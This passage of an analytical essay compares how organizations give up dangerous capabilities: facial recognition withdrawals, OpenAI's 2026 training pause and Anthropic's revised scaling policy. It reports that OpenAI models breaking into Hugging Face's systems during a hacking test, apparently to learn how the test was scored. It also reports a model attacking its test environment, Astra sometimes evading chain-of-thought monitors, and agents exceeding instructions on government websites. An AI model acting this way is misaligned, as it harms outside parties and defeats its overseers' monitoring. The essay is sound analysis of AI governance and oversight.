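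Money is a weak explanation for IBM's return. The contract, which could run until 2031, brings in about $14 million a year if spread over five years, or roughly 0.02 percent of IBM's 2023 revenue. A company can easily give up a small product, but it can also drift back into selling it through one ordinary contract, long after the protests have ended.

### Amazon and Microsoft keep their limits

Amazon has not announced an end to its moratorium, but outsiders have struggled to tell how much it restricts the company. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. Neither the department nor Amazon would say whether that included facial recognition, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. A former employee, Charles Forrest, claims in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition's biometric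 services to British police. Amazon denies breaking its pledge, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. In July 2026, Rekognition's public feature list still included face comparison and face search (AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*).

Microsoft's website still prohibited use "by or for state or local police in the US" when Wilding asked in 2023. That wording does not mention federal agencies or foreign police. Congress has not passed the national law that Smith made the condition for lifting the limit.

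### Meta's return and the smart glasses

In October 2024, three months after the Texas settlement, Meta announced two new uses of facial recognition. One compares faces in suspicious advertisements with those of celebrities, to catch scammers who use their pictures. The other lets people recover a stolen account by sending a video of their face. Meta said it would delete the face data after each comparison. It had reserved the right to such uses in 2021, so the announcement did not break a promise. Meta left Illinois, Texas, Britain and the European Union out of the first rollout, then added Britain and the European Union in 2025.

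Meta's work on smart glasses is harder to reconcile with what it said in 2021. Input reported that Facebook had been considering facial recognition for glasses since at least February of that year, months before it shut down photo tagging. On June 4, 2026, *WIRED* reported that the app for Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses, which was on more than 50 million phones, contained code for a feature called NameTag. The feature would turn faces the camera saw into templates and compare them with others stored on the wearer's phone. Meta had not switched it on but had been adding its main parts since January, according to *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026).

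Meta called the work "purely exploratory" and said it had made "no final decision", according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026). Meta removed the code the next day. In 2021 Pesenti had promised that the company would "continue to be public about intended use" of such technology, yet the public learned about NameTag from reporters who had examined the app.

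They could do so because Meta had put the code on its customers' phones. Nobody outside Amazon can inspect Rekognition this way, because it runs on Amazon's own computers. Most frontier models also run on company computers rather than on customers' devices.

Meta remained interested in facial recognition after the removal. In August 2026 it received a patent on a system that would recognize people through glasses and assemble video highlights of an evening, according to *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026). Companies patent many things they never sell, so this is weak evidence that a launch is coming, though Meta has not publicly ruled one out.

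### Clearview AI and the police market

Police who wanted facial recognition could buy it elsewhere. Clearview AI, a small American company, built its database by copying photos from websites without asking anyone. According to The Next Web, it was already selling searches to hundreds of law enforcement agencies when IBM withdrew. In 2023 Clearview's chief executive told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches. Facial recognition was Clearview's whole business, so leaving the market would have meant closing the company.

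Demand has also grown in Britain. In January 2026 the Home Office said it would pay for 40 more vans that scan passing faces, bringing the total to 50, according to Statewatch. The companies' withdrawals may have slowed adoption by some American police departments for a while, and they kept Amazon's and Microsoft's sales staff out of the market. There is little sign that the withdrawals reduced police use of facial recognition overall.

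Lawsuits did restrict Clearview. In a 2022 settlement with the ACLU under the Illinois law, it agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States and, for five years, to anyone in Illinois, including the police. It kept its police customers in the other 49 states. A later class action settlement gave the people in its database a 23 percent stake in the company, which could not afford to pay them in cash.

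### Whether deletion or liability made the withdrawals last

Meta's deletion of a billion templates, the data its system ran on, fell short of termination because Meta could have rebuilt them fairly quickly. Templates are calculated from photos, and Meta still had the photos and DeepFace. The deletion mainly meant that Meta would have to ask users for consent again if it wanted to bring tagging back. South Africa gave up more when it closed the plant that had made its bomb uranium, because a later government could not have rebuilt the plant in a few weeks, as Meta might have rebuilt its templates.

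Liability did more to restrain Meta. The company has not brought back its old photo tagging, and it limited the uses it introduced in 2024, as one would expect from the lawsuits. It promised to delete the face data quickly, and at first it did not offer these uses in the two states where lawsuits had cost it about $2 billion. But the threat of lawsuits did not stop Meta from building NameTag and sending it to millions of phones. Bad publicity led Meta to remove the code within a day.

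Amazon's moratorium has formally lasted more than six years without deletion or a large settlement. Amazon gives up very little by keeping the moratorium, and lifting it would require a public announcement that campaigners would attack. IBM's promise was vaguer, which let the company return to facial recognition without an announcement. Journalists who read a procurement notice pointed out the conflict with that promise.

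## OpenAI pauses training in the summer of 2026

The companies that limited facial recognition gave up a minor product, but OpenAI's whole business depends on frontier models. In the summer of 2026, it stopped part of the work on its next ones. By early September, it had restarted its largest training run and released Astra, the model whose hacking abilities had worried the company.

### The July incident and the first halt

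In July, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking abilities gained unauthorized access to outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to the cause, and the company publicly took responsibility on July 21, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

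OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize how serious this was, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company monitored many of its training runs but not the tests in question. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

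OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. By July 30, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the incident forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI gave details only on August 18, after the two weeks were over. It had never paused development over safety until then, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

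An accident therefore caused the first halt. OpenAI's written thresholds cannot have caused it, because the company reached its first conclusion about Astra a week after Altman spoke. According to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*, Altman later gave *TIME* a broader reason, that research had shown "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behavior that departs from what the developer intends.

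### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates this conclusion to the previous night, after several days of tests. Astra had played no part in the July incident.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during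 development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, because it could attack OpenAI's own systems or escape from them. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

This leaves the company considerable discretion. The framework lists example safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the document on August 18. Like DuPont, OpenAI judged for itself whether its condition had been met. It also had to define what would satisfy that condition, and it did so when it already had the model.

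On August 7, OpenAI announced stricter controls for Astra, such as isolated test environments and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent, and stopped only the Astra work that did not yet meet them. This is defensible, since the company was specifying safeguards as the framework required and had not confirmed that the model was Critical. A stricter reader could object that OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra until it had shown that these controls were good enough for a Critical model.

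### What stopped and what carried on

OpenAI described several halts of different lengths, mainly in its August 18 announcement and in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1. News reports often said simply that the company had paused training.

| Work | What happened |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters with code execution or tools that could reach the internet | Stopped right after the July incident; a more limited route for running code returned "fairly quickly", and staff reviewed the rest case by case |
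| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment, including some training of Astra | Stopped for two weeks, then continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until August 28 |
| Astra and cyber research that did not meet the new security rules | Stopped from August 7; a significant number of these workloads were still waiting on August 18 |
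| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on September 1 |
| Customer products, other research, smaller training runs and evaluations | Continued |

The large run was apparently meant for later versions of Astra, so holding it back did not have to delay the version that OpenAI released in September. But the company says it also delayed parts of that version's development and release.

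OpenAI treated the research model chiefly responsible for the July incident more severely. In a July 28 update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. This was the closest thing to a termination that summer, but OpenAI kept the model and could presumably decrypt it. OpenAI had never intended to release the model, so it lost no sales by locking it away. Because OpenAI kept the model, investigators could still study it, whereas the South African government made inspectors' work harder by destroying its weapons records.

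GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part in the intrusion. OpenAI did not announce any interruption to that product. It argued that the public version's safeguards, which it had switched off for the test, would have prevented the incident.

### What the pause cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a figure. It moved staff to security and alignment work and had to rebuild much of the environment in which it trains and tests models. Forlini reports that experts told *Fortune* the computing used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but this estimate does not cover the pause itself. Because OpenAI kept its products running, the pause probably cost it little immediate revenue. The larger loss was time, which matters to a company with close competitors.

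OpenAI will continue to spend extra computing power on monitoring, which it now requires whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which read the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20 percent as much computing as the inference being monitored, where inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting the numbers inside it.

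The Next Web described this as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. Reinforcement learning uses computing both to generate the model's attempts at a task and to update the model afterward, and the 20 percent applies only to generating attempts. If, for example, half of a run's computing went to generating attempts, monitoring would add about 10 percent to the total. That is still a substantial permanent use of computing, and it is stronger evidence of a change in policy than a two-week halt.

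### The restart and the release of Astra

On August 18, Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Ten days later, OpenAI restarted the large run. On September 1, it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also said it had judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

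OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had ever "broadly deployed". OpenAI restricted only the model's most advanced hacking abilities, which it gave first to a small group of testers and then to a wider program for defenders.

OpenAI had some good evidence that Astra would behave better than its predecessor, Sol. The company built a simulation from the hardest tasks in the July test and watched whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. In another set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol. But OpenAI had modeled the simulation on an accident that had already happened, and it warned that future incidents might look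 different.

The company also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Most of OpenAI's evidence of evasion came from such tests, and the company found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary text. Still, much of the new protection depended on reading the chain of thought. On September 8, Fortune (2026) reported Pachocki's warning that one of the main tools AI companies use to check their models for misbehavior was becoming less effective.

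### Who decided, and what outsiders could check

OpenAI decided for itself that it was safe to resume. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints the group's members. That person also makes the final decision, and can make it without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. No outsider has to approve a restart or a release. The Next Web reported that the company had dissolved its preparedness team in July and had described the move as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing.

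The new procedures give staff more power to stop a single run. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. As in the mirror life scientists' proposal, the burden of proof is on those who want to go ahead. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve its restart, but did not say who these people would be.

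Outsiders had good access to part of the evidence. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety research groups, to study its models' behavior. The groups received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning. Their 91-page report, published on August 26, found that the models had already worked out how to produce the test's answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored them. In July OpenAI had said that the models were looking for the answers. The company's own August report also revised that account, but the transcripts let the two groups check it themselves.

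The transcripts focused on July 7 to 13, before OpenAI knew what its models had done. METR and Redwood could therefore say a lot about the incident, but not whether training had stopped afterward or whether the new safeguards justified resuming it. OpenAI's report also left out the instructions that its researchers had given the models. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organizations test Astra's abilities. Such tests can show how dangerous a model is, but not whether a company is training another one.

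The public learned of the intrusion because it damaged another company, which announced it before OpenAI understood what had happened. A pause in training leaves no similar evidence for outsiders, so they mostly had to rely on OpenAI's statements about when work stopped and resumed.

### Whether a leading lab will stop

The pause shows that a leading developer can stop valuable work without a law, a court order or an agreement with its rivals. Axios reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI held back its largest run for more than five weeks after taking responsibility for the incident. It acted on Astra before it was certain that the model had crossed the threshold. It also does not seem to have used a clause in its framework that lets it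 lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. That clause requires OpenAI to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival.

The skeptical view is that OpenAI was making repairs. It had found a serious security failure in its systems and responded as any company might by shutting down part of a factory after an accident. It kept selling its products, always intended to release Astra, and restarted once its engineers had built better controls. Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look careful without slowing so much that customers would leave. It also noted that some people in the industry credited the pauses to the employees' letter calling for joint pacing. The letter can be only part of the explanation, since OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the incident.

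The skeptics' description of the pause as a repair is more accurate, but stopping to make a repair can still be warranted. By its own threshold, OpenAI stopped some of the right work at roughly the right time in August, although it had missed the warnings in May. The episode did not show whether OpenAI would continue a pause if it could not find a fix within weeks, or if a competitor released a much better model in the meantime. The biologists' pauses on bird flu research also ended with rules for continuing, but the first lasted a year and the second more than three. The Rundown AI wrote that individual restraint is possible but that sustaining it across competing labs is harder.

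Less than a month after restarting the large run, OpenAI again halted training of its latest models, following the disclosure that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. This second halt supports both views. OpenAI was willing to stop twice, which makes the first pause look less like a one-time reaction to bad publicity. But the safeguards it approved in August also look less convincing, because either they failed to prevent the new behavior, or the behavior was older and OpenAI took until late September to find or disclose it.

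On November 18 OpenAI published a fuller set of safeguards for research, internal use and public release. It now trains models in environments without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. Research systems must stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). These measures help OpenAI stop a model quickly, but the company still decides when to give the order and when to start again. The European Commission has also asked OpenAI how it contains and tests its models.

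## Anthropic promises to pause, then withdraws the promise

Five months before its rival OpenAI first halted training, Anthropic withdrew a promise to halt its own if its safeguards fell behind. It had made the promise in September 2023, when it became the first company to publish a frontier safety policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI.

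### The 2023 promise

Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with required safeguards. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to make them safe.

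Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that developers would have needed to train an equally capable model without newer techniques. The company designed the tests to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of real danger, so a model that narrowly passed one test would face the next before it could become dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, staff would pause training until they had put the safeguards in place or shown that the test was too cautious. If a model was already past the danger point, they would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

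The company could get out of its promise in two ways. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in consultation with governments. Ordinary competition did not qualify as an emergency, and in a footnote Anthropic rejected the argument that other companies' dangerous models could make its own acceptable, because that would encourage a "race to the bottom".

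Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the second exception. The new clause, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. A commercial rival could now trigger the exception, so all of Anthropic's commitments had become conditional in principle, as Williams and Freund point out. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

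The policy did change what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a good case that its models would give little help to amateurs seeking chemical or biological weapons, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who advised on the policy, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to trick without a policy very much like this one. But in the same month, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

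### What version 3.0 changed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole document with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic removed the promise to pause and turned several demanding safeguards into recommendations, including security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves and a "strong argument" that the most advanced models will not cause a catastrophe.

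Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons as a commitment of its own. It also promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders must review a risk report if it covers a model above the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. The company may now justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose, an argument it rejected in 2023. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report.

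The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its latest model had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 kept only a much higher threshold, for what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model, which could compress two years of AI progress into one.

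In an appendix, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on what its competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
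| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it can do so |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

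These commitments do not cover the most likely situation, in which several developers are closely matched and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic would then have no clear lead, and it could not say that every competitor had contained the risk. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies. In April, after readers asked for clarification, the company added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so.

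### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

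In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added two practical problems. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high. This ambiguity made it hard to persuade governments or rivals to act. Second, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards needed for later levels. Anthropic cited the think tank RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

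Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post that he described as his own views. He wrote that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought that by then the company could secure its models against states only by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting their use so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not rule out Anthropic pausing alone to "sound the alarm" in some future situation, but he did not want it to commit to that in advance.

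Karnofsky also argued that the promise made it harder to be honest about risk. Staff knew that if they declared a model over one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause or slowdown, which could do the company great damage. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

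This account is credible because it does not flatter his employer, and it fits what happened at DuPont, which also judged for itself whether it had to keep an expensive promise. Anthropic could have relieved the pressure by letting somebody else decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, but it mostly chose to make crossing one less burdensome.

The competitive argument is also stronger against long pauses than short ones. OpenAI's halts in the summer of 2026 lasted weeks, and it still released one of the world's most capable models in September. A company that stopped for two years would probably lose much more. Anthropic had reason to worry because its old policy set no limit on how long a pause could last. But it could have replaced that policy with a promise to stop for a fixed period while outsiders examined the evidence.

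### The critics and the replies

Williams and Freund say the new policy reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same, or if it has a clear lead. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, because it would have required a sacrifice. A report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but defended going ahead would not get the same attention.

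Even so, they viewed the update more favorably after studying it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Their suggestions were modest: Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required board approval for its most capable models. They also argued that a company that blames competition for its choices should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry slowdown in September, seven months after the company withdrew the promise.

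Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, was harsher. He agreed that Anthropic should not pause merely because it once said it would, and he praised the company for changing the policy before it had to break it. But he thought that people had relied on the promise and that Anthropic should face consequences for withdrawing it. In his view, the policy was enforced by the prospect of people getting angry if Anthropic broke its commitments, so such a promise cannot restrain a company if critics accept every good explanation for abandoning it.

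The dispute over what Anthropic had promised concerns both the policy's text and what employees said about it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what, and that his own writing on such policies had always discussed exceptions. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom critics quoted, answered that he had only defended the policy as clear about when the company would pause, and had not claimed that Anthropic could never change it.

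The critics have the stronger argument. The policy always allowed amendments, but Anthropic printed the pause commitment in bold type in 2023. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Drake Thomas, another employee, wrote that many staff, including himself, had shown poor judgment by presenting the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He also thought the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety.

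Mowshowitz also objected that Anthropic was now willing to cross dangerous thresholds before any rival did. Anthropic's argument against pausing on its own only partly answers this objection, because it can justify keeping up with less careful rivals but is a poor reason for getting ahead of them. Anthropic seems to accept this, since the first commitment in its appendix would require it to slow down if it had a clear lead.

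### Claude Mythos Preview

After February, Anthropic acted more cautiously than its new policy required. In April 2026 it announced that it would not broadly release Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of organizations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

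Version 3.0 has no threshold for hacking, so the policy did not oblige Anthropic to do this. Earlier versions had listed cyber operations only as something the company was assessing, and Version 3.0 dropped even that mention. The decision therefore supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act carefully without a rule that forces it to. It also served Anthropic's interests. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* noted that the company would look responsible and that rivals would find the model harder to copy. The magazine called the arrangement a cartel that could shut out smaller competitors, but preferred it to waiting for regulators.

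The wider public waited about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. This was a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave up sales by holding back the earlier model, but it could sell most of the same capability soon afterward. A restricted release also lets a company keep training its next model, which the 2023 promise would have stopped.

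### Crossing the threshold in November

The first real test of the new policy came in the autumn. By then version 3.4, in force since July, had redefined the threshold for automated research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research.

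Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times more computing power than the year before and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a single year would have to bring that much to count as double. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough, because research can run into other limits.

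On November 5, METR, one of the groups that had examined OpenAI's July incident, published two assessments based on Anthropic's internal data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed, but readers could not check its reasoning.

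Five days later Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based the decision "on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that one day earlier Anthropic had published a safety document judging that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

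The policy did not require a pause at this point. It called for ambitious research into security, detailed logs of the company's AI development, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, better searches for ways around its safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic had already started much of this. It had launched the security projects by April and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards in October, almost three months early. The commitments to delay probably did not apply either. They applied only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that all of them had contained the risk, and OpenAI's recent progress made the first hard to claim.

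Anthropic does not seem to have delayed any training or release because of the announcement. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy. Under the old policy, the same declaration would have required Anthropic to stop, invoke its exception for careless rivals, or amend the policy under pressure. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 took its threshold from the older policy's highest level for AI research, and Karnofsky had written that crossing that level would require a pause or slowdown.

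The announcement is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument about honesty. Once crossing the threshold no longer meant a pause, Anthropic declared early that it had been crossed, based on a forecast. But it had other reasons to do so. Companies that sell shares have to tell investors about important risks, and METR had just published doubts about its earlier judgment. Candor about a threshold is also easier when crossing it has few consequences.

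It is harder to say whether a halt was warranted. The best argument against one is METR's finding that the risk was low, but that finding covered July's models, and Anthropic's announcement was about models it had not yet built. The old policy would have required the company to stop until it had answered that question, whereas the new one lets it continue while it looks for the answer.

### How other companies allow for rivals

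OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies also take competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This clause resembles the exception in Anthropic's second policy, but it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was about to reach the threshold.

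Google DeepMind's condition is broader. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers did the same. It did not say how many developers would have to join or what it would do if one refused.

OpenAI's wording is the most demanding of the three, because the company has to halt or add safeguards unless a rival has already released something worse. Anthropic's is the most detailed about when it will delay, but it requires evidence that competitors may never share. All three policies would allow the companies to cite the same careless developer as a reason to continue.

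## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the nine cases on the questions from the first section. Its entries describe the situation around the time of the owner's main decision.

| Case | Who decided | Worth to the owner | Substitute | Constituency | Rivals | Outside pressure | Outside checks | What the owner kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
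| US biological weapons | President Nixon | Low | Nuclear weapons | Weak | Soviet program continued | Anger over chemical weapons | None | Defensive research, staff, a CIA toxin store | Ended |
| Soviet biological weapons | Party leaders expanded it; Yeltsin tried to end it | High to its sponsors | Nuclear weapons, which the sponsors thought insufficient | Strong and secret | Sponsors claimed the US had continued | American and British demands from 1990 | Civilian sites only | Closed military institutes | Ended on paper |
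| South African bombs | President de Klerk | Low after the Angolan settlement | Conventional forces | Small | Weaker neighbors | Sanctions and isolation | IAEA, after dismantling | Enriched uranium | Ended |
| Libyan weapons programs | Gaddafi | High hopes, few results | None; trade and recognition as payment | Some officials | Minor factor | Sanctions, threats, exposure of the supplier | Inspectors removed equipment | Filled chemical shells | Ended, apart from the shells |
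| DuPont's CFCs | Senior managers | 2 percent of sales | New coolants | Strong until the mid-1980s | Treaty bound them | Scientists, senators, regulators | Partly, by measuring the air | Business in substitutes | Ended, after at least seven more years |
| Biologists' pauses | Scientists, later funders | High to researchers | Safer experiments | The researchers themselves | Most paused too | Laboratory accidents, public concern | Few | Samples, knowledge, staff | Mostly paused and resumed |
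| Facial recognition | Company heads | Low | Not needed | Small | Specialists kept selling | Protests and lawsuits | Few | Software and photos | Withdrawn; IBM and Meta partly came back |
| OpenAI's training pause | Company leaders | Very high | None | Most of the company | Kept working | Publicity after the break-in | Of the incident, not of the pause | The models | Paused and resumed |
| Anthropic's promise | Company leaders | Very high | None | Most of the company | Main reason for the change | Criticism | Partial, with redactions | Everything | Promise withdrawn without a pause |

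Four of the nine produced lasting endings: the American biological weapons, the South African bombs, Libya's nuclear program and DuPont's CFCs.

### What the capability was worth

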